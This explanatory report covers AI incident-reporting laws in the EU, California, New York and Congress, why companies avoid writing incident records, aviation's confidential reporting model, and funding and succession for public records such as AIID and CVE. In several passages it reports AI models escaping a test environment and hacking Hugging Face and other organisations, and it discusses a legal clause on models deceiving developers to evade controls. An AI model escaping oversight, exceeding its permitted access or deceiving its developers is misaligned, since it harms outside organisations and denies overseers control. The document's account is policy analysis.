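| Who reports | Makers of "high-risk" AI systems | Developers of the most powerful models | Large developers of such models | Anyone who chooses to |
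| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Stolen or altered model files that lead to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer and so raises catastrophic risk | The same as California | A flaw, whether or not it has harmed anyone |
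| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | A yearly anonymised summary | No duty to publish reports | Undecided |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, but the high-risk rules it depends on start in December 2027 | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Not law |

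Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the time limit for reporting an incident starts on the day the company learns of it. The company may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to act and must notify the European Commission at once.

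Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in another chapter. The European Union delayed that chapter's main sections in July. They start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then Article 73 has little or nothing to apply to. Even afterwards, a system that was on the market before the relevant date falls outside the act unless its maker changes the design significantly. A bank's supplier that starts selling a biased credit model in November 2027, and leaves it alone, may never have to report anything. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

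Companies also have little guidance. The act required the European Commission to issue some by August 2025. The Commission published a draft in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. Their makers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's form for these reports makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 55 and Article 73 reports go to different offices, and that no office has to combine or publish them.

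The public may still learn how some cases end. Under the July amendments, the AI Office enforces the act for systems whose makers also built the underlying model, and for very large online platforms. In those cases it must publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises, with the company's name and any penalty. An incident that never leads to a formal investigation need not appear anywhere, so the European public gets something like a court's judgments without the list of cases filed.

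California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Members of the public may also send reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the statute exempts companies' reports from the state's public records law. Mengesha and colleagues say the law has no public disclosure requirement, which is true of individual reports. But from 1 January 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The office must combine and anonymise the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

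Keeping developers anonymous will be hard because the law covers only a handful of them. If the summary describes a model that escaped its developer's control, readers will try to guess which of five or six companies built it. Officials can prevent that only by making the description vague, which would make it less useful to safety engineers.

New York first proposed to define incidents by large-scale harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced the 72-hour deadline and a new office in the state's financial regulator that will issue annual reports.

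Reporting under H.R. 9333 would be voluntary. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June. A replacement text, U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), followed two days later. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, support voluntary reporting and set up a national database of AI flaws. The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow an AI system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if no harm follows. For incidents, NIST would only ask experts whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost, and report to Congress within three years. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

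Other proposals in Washington would go further. In July PYMNTS, a business news site, described a bipartisan draft from two House members that would require developers to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside the United States and Europe, China also has mandatory reporting, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), though Mengesha and colleagues leave it out.

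### What the laws would miss

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. They argue that the act required the report in this case but may not require one for future incidents.

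By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

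The incident is just as hard to place under California's law. Nobody died or was injured, so the clause on loss of control does not apply. The clause on deception covers a model that tricks its developer to get past controls, but excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI designed the evaluation to test hacking, and lawyers could argue about whether escaping from the test counts as behaviour it was designed to produce.

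The table applies the laws to harms like those in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

| Event | Must anyone report it in the EU? | In California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
| A credit model penalises people in certain postcodes | From December 2027, if it breaks fundamental-rights law and the system is new or much changed | No |
| A companion chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide | Possibly, if it uses one of the most powerful models | Probably not |
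| A lawyer files invented citations | No | No |
| Agents escape a test and hack another company | Yes in the July case, according to Bastians and Herbosch | Unclear |

Even if governments published every report, the reports would replace very little of what AIID collects from the news. They would mostly add events inside a few large companies, the kind of event least likely to appear in news-based records.

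### Why companies avoid writing things down

AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, expected companies and governments to contribute to a shared pool of incident data. In June 2026 McGregor conceded that this had not happened in the way he hoped. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. People can sue for damages only if they can show harm, and an incident report is a record of harm.
2. The other side in a lawsuit can demand such records in discovery.
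3. Companies therefore avoid writing them.
4. Shared data therefore stays thin, although companies understand their own failures best.
5. Governments find it politically easier to collect security data, which threatens companies less.
6. Governments should therefore begin with AI security incidents and widen the collection later.

The claim about discovery is sound, though lawyers can keep some documents from being disclosed. McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. Confidential legal advice is generally protected from discovery, but the facts behind it are not, and a company can't keep a document confidential just by sending it through a lawyer. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A law firm had directed the work, but the judge concluded the bank would have needed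 much the same report for business reasons.

The evidence that companies stop writing records is weaker. McGregor himself says that many collect user complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws without calling them incidents, and a plaintiff's lawyer can demand those as well. Avoiding the word "harm" may weaken the record more than it weakens a plaintiff's case, because an engineer who describes only the software fault will leave out what happened to the user. McGregor also cites a March 2026 jury verdict that held Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. A company's lawyers could read that verdict as a reason to write less or to prove that the company had looked for problems.

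Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) gives two views on how reporting AI incidents affects a company's legal risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said that reporting could open companies to litigation and that this would hurt a proposal's chances. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replied that good reporting lowers the risk, since a company in court has to show it acted reasonably. Both can be right, because a report followed by a repair is good evidence of care, while a report that managers ignored for a year may be the plaintiff's strongest evidence. When the first complaint arrives, a company does not know which kind of report it is writing, so its lawyers have reason to be nervous.

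Public data from companies is thin, as Allmendinger and colleagues found in investor filings. Fear of lawsuits may be one cause, but so may embarrassment, trade secrets and the absence of any duty to report. Makers of driverless cars face lawsuits over crashes, yet they report those crashes because a US regulator requires it. Liability may explain why companies don't volunteer records, but it hasn't stopped governments from obtaining them by law.

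McGregor's advice to start with security depends on a difference that Pustozerova and colleagues describe. In a security incident, an outsider attacks a system, and the company that runs it is usually the victim. In a safety incident, the system harms somebody else, so reporting it is much closer to admitting fault. Governments also have decades of practice with security data, including a shared catalogue of software flaws. McGregor contrasts this with the product safety agency's power to publish hazards, which he calls hard-won and still contested, and the Company Doe case supports him.

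Security data leave out the people who most need a record, such as the rejected borrower and the bereaved family, because they are not victims of an attack on an AI system. There may also be few incidents to collect, since Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers still mostly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing. The July break-in at Hugging Face does not fit either category neatly, because it was a security incident in which the attacker was another company's AI.

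McGregor's plan is a sensible way to get a reluctant government started, especially one that can't pass a mandatory law. California's and New York's laws are evidence that legislators can sometimes require safety reports from the beginning, though they seem to have accepted narrow triggers and confidentiality in exchange. McGregor hopes that governments will collect more kinds of reports once they have the staff and experience, but a security agency would have little reason of its own to start asking about credit scores.

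### Aviation's bargain

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report mistakes in confidence. Many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. NASA removes the names and puts many of the reports in a public database, where engineers can read what went wrong.

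This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. A separate law bars the board's conclusions from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but allows its investigators' factual reports. That lets the board publish a frank account of the cause without making one side's case in court.

Aviation keeps names confidential in reports of minor events and publishes reports of serious ones. The AI laws do nearly the reverse, since they require reports of deaths and catastrophes but keep them from the public. The Future Society's proposal is closer to aviation's system, with mandatory reports of deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons such as biological agents, and voluntary reports of near misses. The proposal would still need to specify what the public can read.

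NASA's confidential reporting system is most worth copying for near misses inside AI companies, because no regulator can make people report events that nobody else knows about. Engineers, contractors and safety testers could report to a body that has no power to fine their employer, and the public could read their accounts with the names removed. NASA's system has survived even though pilots' protection is incomplete. In 2008, for example, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to shield an airline's own voluntary safety reports from discovery after a crash.

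Some of the reasons confidential reporting works in aviation do not apply to AI. Pilots have a personal reason to report dangerous mistakes, because the next one may kill them, but a chatbot's developers are seldom the people it injures. NASA's promise also protects individuals from losing their licences. Protecting a whole company from paying its victims would be a much larger benefit, so lawmakers should require more in return, such as publication of what happened. A narrower rule could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let them demand the logs and emails behind it.

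### What a lawsuit can open

Events described in a confidential report can still become public if someone sues. A complaint is normally public, and discovery can force a company to hand over records that a regulator never asked for. Most of these records go only to the other side, often under an order that forbids sharing them. A record becomes part of the court file when a party attaches it to a motion or uses it at trial. A company that wants it sealed then needs a reason like those the Fourth Circuit would accept.

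For example, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The allegation is now on the public record, and the lawsuit may make public internal documents that would have stayed confidential in a report to the state's emergency office.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for routine publication because few victims can afford to sue, a settlement can end discovery early, and lawsuits tend to cover the events that were already best known.

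### Publish the report's existence first

A government could keep a report partly secret by announcing that it has received the report and releasing the details later, when doing so is safer or fairer. Existing systems differ in what they publish and what they keep confidential.

| System | What the public gets early | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Court docket with a sealed filing | A number, a date and a vague description | The document, if a judge unseals it |
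| Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers | Within a week, the software maker, the product and the date of the report | Technical details, usually within about four months |
| National Transportation Safety Board | A preliminary account in about a month | The probable cause, often after a year or more |
| Driverless-car crash data | The company, date and place; the company may withhold its description of the crash | Often nothing more |
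| SaferProducts.gov | The report and the company's comment, normally after ten business days | Corrections |
| California's AI law | Nothing | A yearly summary without names |

Project Zero's method is the most useful of these for AI incidents because the release date is fixed in advance, so the software maker can't extend the secrecy by doing nothing. A sealed court filing has no such date, which is one reason old seals last so long.

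Suppose a company reports on 3 March that its AI system contributed to a death. A regulator could handle the report like this:

1. On 4 March it adds entry 14 to a public register, with the company's name, the date, the category "death" and the words "cause not established".
2. The entry shows that the regulator will publish the report on 30 August, 180 days after it arrived.
3. The company may ask for more time or for cuts. It has to give reasons, and the regulator publishes its decision.
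4. On 30 August the regulator publishes the report without the victim's name, medical details or working instructions for an attack.
5. If the investigation clears the AI system, the regulator marks the entry "overturned" and keeps it.

Like the rule for sealing court records, the third step requires the company to justify secrecy and lets the public see that it asked. The 180-day period is arbitrary, and a regulator could choose 90 days for a simple fault or a year for a complicated case involving a death.

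Companies will fairly object that a bare entry invites people to imagine the worst, so they should be able to attach a short statement on the first day. The objection is weaker here than it was for Company Doe, because the company itself has reported the event. Attackers are a more serious concern, since they could learn where to look from an entry like "security flaw, Company X, not yet fixed". In those cases the first entry could leave out the product, or the company's name too, until the flaw is fixed.

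Naming companies immediately would also discourage voluntary reports, because companies can choose not to file them. A register should name companies that are legally required to report, and give those that report voluntarily protections closer to the ones NASA gives pilots who report safety problems. H.R. 9333 would leave room for this distinction, because it would have NIST help develop norms on when to disclose incidents publicly.

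Numbering entries consecutively would make the register useful even before their contents became public. Journalists could see that entry 9 was three months overdue and ask why. Researchers could compare the register with AIID and count the reported deaths that had never made the news. European regulators could already publish each entry's number, date and category of harm without revealing a trade secret, since these details disclose almost nothing about how a system works.

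## Who pays to keep a public record running

A regulator could run a register of incident reports out of its ordinary budget. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no such budget, and its hosting costs jumped in December 2025. McGregor (2026) explained in *Funding the AIID* that traffic had exceeded the servers' free capacity. In November, the site sent out enough data to copy the database nearly 80,000 times. It had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and McGregor wondered whether AI agents were adding to the traffic.

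Hosting is one of three costs that the operator of a public record has to cover:

- Serving the data costs more as people and programs request more pages.
- Editing costs more as incidents multiply, however few people read about them.
- Keeping the record alive if its operator fails costs little each year, but somebody has to pay for it in advance, when the money seems to buy nothing.

Editing is probably AIID's largest cost. Suppose each new incident takes an editor three hours. The 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 would then take 444 hours, which is most of a full-time job for one person over those months, not counting time to correct older entries. Servers donated by a cloud company wouldn't reduce this work, because an editor would still have to decide, for example, whether two articles describe the same crash.

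Each way of raising money also rewards the operator for something.

| Way to pay | Example | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from all readers | PACER | Keeping the records behind a paywall |
| Fees from heavy users | Free Law Project's paid data services | Making the paid service much better than the free one |
| Fixed payments from agencies | The Open Courts Act, a bill in Congress | Keeping a few government offices satisfied |
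| Grants | Foundations' gifts to AIID | Starting new projects |
| Donations | Free Law Project's monthly members | Covering subjects that donors already care about |
| Sponsorship | Compliance firms' support for AIID | Collecting what the sponsors can use |
| A government contract | The CVE list of software flaws | Meeting one customer's terms |

### Charging litigants instead of readers

PACER's fees bring in about $150 million a year, so anyone who wants to abolish them has to find other money. The Open Courts Act of 2026 would do so in three stages, according to the text that the U.S. Senate published:

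1. Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, the Judicial Conference would set an extra fee for anyone outside government who runs up $25,000 or more in PACER charges in a quarter or uses bulk downloads. The money would help build a new system.
2. When that system opens, five or six years after the bill becomes law, reading would become free. Federal agencies would pay the courts each year what they used to pay PACER, adjusted for inflation.
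3. If that did not cover the running costs in the first full year, the Conference would charge people who file cases, with higher fees for larger and more complex claims.

At 12 cents a page, a user reaches the $25,000 limit after buying about 208,000 pages in a quarter. Companies that resell court data probably buy that many. The researcher with 300,000 pages to read would also owe the extra fee if she bought them all in one quarter and no court had exempted her. She could avoid it by spreading the purchase over two quarters.

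The bill doesn't set the filing fees, so any estimate of them is rough. In 2024 the courts spent $161.7 million on everything that PACER fees pay for. Senator Wyden expects the new system to save more than $60 million a year, according to Sen. John Kennedy's announcement, which would leave about $100 million to cover. The Justice Department alone pays PACER about $5 million. If all the agencies together paid $10 million, filers would have to pay the other $90 million, an average of $600 each for 150,000 filers. The agency total and the number of filers are guesses, but agency payments alone are very unlikely to be enough.

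Charging filers is fairer than charging readers, because the courts need the filing system for their cases anyway. But a high fee could stop people from suing. The bill exempts anyone whose adjusted gross income was below $250,000 and lets judges waive the fee. Adjusted gross income comes from personal tax returns, so it is unclear how a small business would claim the exemption.

The bill also deals with the kind of surplus that led to the lawsuit over PACER fees. If more than $50 million from the new fees remained uncommitted at the end of a year, the excess would go to the Treasury, and the Conference would have to review its fees.

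The weakest part is the money for construction. In a June 2026 letter to senators, Fix the Court and 23 other groups, including Free Law Project, said the courts' 2022 estimate of $180 million for consultants was too high. The courts now expect their replacement to cost $700 million to $800 million. To raise that much in five years, the surcharge on heavy users would have to bring in about as much each year as PACER now collects from everyone. Ordinary page fees would almost certainly have to cover most of the cost.

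The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 June. The letter asked the committee to take it up before the August recess and predicted that the judiciary would resist, as it had before. The committee unanimously approved an earlier version in December 2021 and again in December 2022, but that Congress ended before passing it. The current bill will lapse in early January 2027, just as PACER's price goes up, unless Congress passes it first.

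AIID has no equivalent of court filers to charge. The closest substitute for filing fees would be a levy on the companies that build the most widely used AI systems, which only a government could collect. The surcharge on heavy users is easier to copy, since a few automated users probably account for much of AIID's traffic.

### Selling data to the people who use most of it

Free Law Project already earns most of its income this way. Siviq's *Free Law Project* reproduces the organization's 2024 tax return, with the previous year's figures.

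| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for services | $418,037 | $1,037,242 |
| Gifts and grants | $429,961 | $292,701 |
| Investment income | $6,101 | $17,488 |
| Total income | $854,099 | $1,347,431 |
| Spending | $537,117 | $997,897 |

In one year, the share of Free Law Project's income that came from services grew from about half to 77%, while gifts and grants fell by a third. Its tax return lists the services as CourtListener, RECAP, APIs (which let other people's software fetch data) and "Replication", which presumably means keeping an up-to-date copy of the database on a customer's servers. About half the spending went on information technology and most of the rest on four employees.

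Gifts also vary from year to year and can depend on very few people. Based on the return's figures, a single donor appears to have given about $300,000 between 2020 and 2024, a quarter of all gifts to Free Law Project in those years. The organisation could have survived losing that donor, because it had nearly $1 million in the bank at the end of 2024, roughly a year's spending.

Free Law Project's traffic is also growing. It served more than 800 million downloads in 2025, called scaling to that level "difficult and expensive", and aimed for a billion in 2026. Selling data services is a good way to cover this cost, since the paying customers are the ones whose software makes the most requests.

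The same arrangement gives Free Law Project a reason to let the free service fall behind the paid one. Its recent changes have expanded both paid and free access. In May 2026, according to posts on its website, it began including full API access in its memberships, which had started as a scheme for monthly donors. In June it offered legal aid offices the same access free. People can still read and search the site without paying, and researchers and journalists can get its bulk data. Under flat-rate membership, a few members whose software makes many requests can cost more to serve than they pay. Bloomberg Law, a commercial service, placed limits on its customers' previously unlimited access to PACER documents in 2020.

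AIID could sell a fast, reliable data connection in the same way, but its market is smaller. Lawyers need court filings to do their jobs, while few people lose a case or a client by missing an AI incident.

### Sponsors with a use for the data

AIID's finances are much harder to follow. The tax filing of its operator, the Responsible AI Collaborative, shows assets of $1. Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative* quotes the explanation that the Players Philanthropy Fund reports all the expenses. The fund is AIID's fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for another organisation. The arrangement is common and legal, but unlike with Free Law Project, donors can't look up what AIID spends on editing. Cause IQ, which compiles tax data on nonprofits, lists no full-time employees for the Collaborative.

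The site's known funding includes $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation in 2022, as listed by Granted AI, and $100,000 recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. In 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute took over development of the site's code, according to its announcement, *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. This help can save a small organisation a salary, but it lasts only as long as the institute has a use for the software.

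McGregor argues that philanthropy suits new projects better than upkeep, and he invites funders to prove him wrong. AIID's history partly contradicts him, because both of its grants were explicitly for maintaining the database. But neither seems to have become a permanent source of income, which may be his real complaint. Free Law Project's experience supports him more clearly. Amazon gave it an unrestricted $150,000 in 2025, but the award was for speeding up a new website for people without lawyers.

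McGregor sought steady income from firms that help companies manage risk and comply with rules. By his account, these firms already value AIID enough that their advertisements fill the first page of Google results for its web address. In January 2026 the Collaborative started a one-year trial of sponsorship by a limited number of "independent AI safety and compliance organizations". Sponsors get direct input into the database's development, early and guaranteed access to its data, and a chance to share its brand. The leading sponsor is Trustible, which sells AI governance software. In its announcement, *Trustible Leads Inaugural Sponsor Cohort for the AI Incident Database* (2026), the company promised to build AIID's data into that software and to work with the Collaborative on research.

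Some of that research has probably appeared. In August the AI Incident Database published a case study, with McGregor and Atherton among the writers, on matching past incidents to the ways companies plan to use AI. The funding post was labelled "Part I", but no second part had appeared by then. The Collaborative has not said how much the sponsors pay or whether the trial will continue after its first year ends in early 2027.

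Sponsorship could damage AIID's independence. Trustible's customers are companies that use AI, and some of them may appear in AIID's entries. If a newspaper reported that a bank's credit model penalised people in certain postcodes, and the bank was a customer of a sponsor with early access to entries, the sponsor could warn the bank before the public saw the entry. A sponsor with a say in development could also, without any bad intent, steer the editors' limited time toward harms that compliance software can prevent, such as biased hiring. Harms caused by armies, police or scammers would then get less attention, because those groups aren't looking to buy such software.

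Compliance firms have little to gain from hiding incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), because they do better when companies worry about AI. They may even prefer a longer and more alarming list. AI developers would be much worse sponsors, since the entries are often about their own products. Anyone can download the database and compare versions, so a sponsor would find it hard to remove an entry unnoticed. Without sponsors, the AIID might have fewer editors, and a shortage of editors would leave out far more harms than a sponsor's preferences would.

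That reply doesn't cover early access, because outsiders who compare public versions can't tell what sponsors saw first. The meaning of "direct input" also matters, since suggesting a new search feature is harmless and suggesting a new incident category is less so. AIID could keep most of the income and avoid most of the risk by selling sponsors services such as alerts and technical support, while publishing every entry to everyone at the same time. It could also publish sponsorship terms stating that sponsors have no say over individual entries. Limiting each sponsor's share of the budget would help too, since the editors could then afford to lose any one of them.

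Less information is public about how the other two databases are funded. Member governments pay for most of the OECD's work, so its monitor, AIM, probably has the steadiest income of the three, though governments are also responsible for some of the harms it lists. Neither the OECD nor AIAAIC seems to publish what its database costs to run, so users can't judge how long it would last if its backers stopped paying.

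### One government pays for everything

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list nearly lost its funding in April 2025. Security teams around the world use its ID numbers to make sure they are discussing the same software flaw, and AIID borrowed ideas from it. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the list under a contract with the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

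On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the money for its CVE contract would run out the next day. It told the security journalist Brian Krebs that the website would stay up but nobody would add new flaws after 16 April (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Late on 15 April, CISA used an option to extend the contract (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025).

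The extension was for only 11 months, and other organisations planned alternatives without waiting for it to end. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes plans for a nonprofit to take over the work, and a separate numbering system from Luxembourg that would not depend on one central office. Competing lists would have protected against another funding gap, but engineers might have had to deal with several numbers for the same flaw.

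The immediate danger to CVE's funding has passed. In *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, Brumfield (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract so that it no longer had a looming expiry date. Unnamed sources said that CISA had also moved the programme from optional spending to a protected line in its budget. According to minutes of a January meeting, the CVE board heard there would be "no funding cliff in March".

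The programme's problem now is too much work. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that the programme had published more than 67,000 flaws by mid-September 2026 and expected 96,000 by the end of the year, partly because AI helps researchers find them. CISA has proposed changes to how the programme is governed and what each record contains. Steady funding based on last year's number of entries may not cover next year's, and AIID could face the same problem if AI use keeps growing.

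Congress may write CISA's role in the vulnerability programme into law. A proposal reported in June would do this through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Under one version, analysed by the security company runZero, CISA would go from sponsoring the list to operating it, and a formal board would govern it. In August, DiMolfetta reported CISA officials' warning that rigid rules could make the programme slower to adapt (2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, according to *The Washington Sun*.

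A law would make it harder for an official to let the contract lapse by accident, but it would also tie the list more closely to one government, which could still cut the programme's budget. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, calls for more international cooperation because the programme relies so heavily on US money and oversight. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that several countries each host a copy of a shared database. This would keep the existing data online, but somebody would still have to pay the people who check new entries.

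MITRE's plan for 16 April shows how a public record usually fails. The site stays up and looks normal, but the editing stops. Security teams soon notice when a flaw is missing from the record, because attackers use it. If an AI incident record stopped being updated, its charts would only show fewer incidents, and readers could mistake the drop for safer AI.

### Preparing for the operator to fail

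Courts already have a place to send their old records, the National Archives. The Open Courts Act would keep the files of a closed case online for at least 15 years or until the courts had sent them to the Archives, whichever came later. A private database has to arrange for someone else to take over its records.

| | AIID | Free Law Project |
|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Yes for the code; publishers own most of the articles | Nearly all of its code; judges' orders have no copyright |
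| Full download | Yes | Yes, as bulk data |
| Copies held elsewhere | Researchers' merged collections, often partial | Millions of items at the Internet Archive, from 2018 |
| Named heir | None announced | None announced |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) publishes its code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it. The licence doesn't cover the articles attached to each incident, so an organisation that took over the database might have to ask hundreds of publishers for permission or replace the full text with links. AIID could avoid this by putting its own summaries, dates and labels under a separate open licence and asking a library to preserve the articles, since libraries have more legal freedom to keep copies.

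Offering downloads protects the data only if someone downloads it regularly. Traffic equal to nearly 80,000 copies of the data in one month was probably mostly page views and automated requests, so it doesn't show how many people have a usable copy. The download should include the edit history and the list of retired incident numbers. Without them, a successor could rebuild the entries but would break old citations.

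Taking over a public record involves more than storing its files, and both projects have already been through a handover. McGregor recalls in an AIID post that the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit group, helped him start the database before the Responsible AI Collaborative took it on. Free Law Project added all of Harvard Law School's scanned court decisions to CourtListener and is now scanning more volumes, continuing where Harvard stopped. In both cases the new operator already cared about the material. By contrast, when AltLaw closed in 2010, its readers had to rely on a company that had promised nothing.

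A workable plan for AIID might look like this:

1. The Collaborative signs an agreement with a university library, which stores a full copy every month and promises to keep it online for at least ten years.
2. It signs another with an organisation that agrees to take over the editing, the web address and the numbering.
3. It puts aside enough money for a year of hosting and six months of one editor's pay, and does not spend it on anything else.
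4. If editors add nothing for 60 days, the site automatically displays the date of the last entry, and both partners receive a warning.
5. Once a year someone outside the organisation rebuilds the site from the library's copy, to find out whether it works.

The plan needs separate partners because a library is good at keeping files but has no staff to judge whether an AI system caused a car crash. The OECD could take over the editing, but it answers to governments. AIAAIC does similar work and knows the subject, though it may be as fragile as AIID. A university research centre that already uses the data seems the most likely candidate, and it would first need to find money for an editor.

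The library should not receive sealed details about victims, and the agreement with the new editors should say whether they inherit those files or the Collaborative destroys them. A family that gave its lawyer's address to one small nonprofit did not agree to share it with any organization that later took over the records.

The reserve in the third step is the part most likely to be left out. McGregor's list of what contributions pay for includes new entries, hosting, methods, code and new projects, but not closing the record down or handing it over. The omission is understandable when hosting costs are rising, but a sponsor could fill the gap cheaply. Paying into a locked reserve would give the sponsor no say over the entries.
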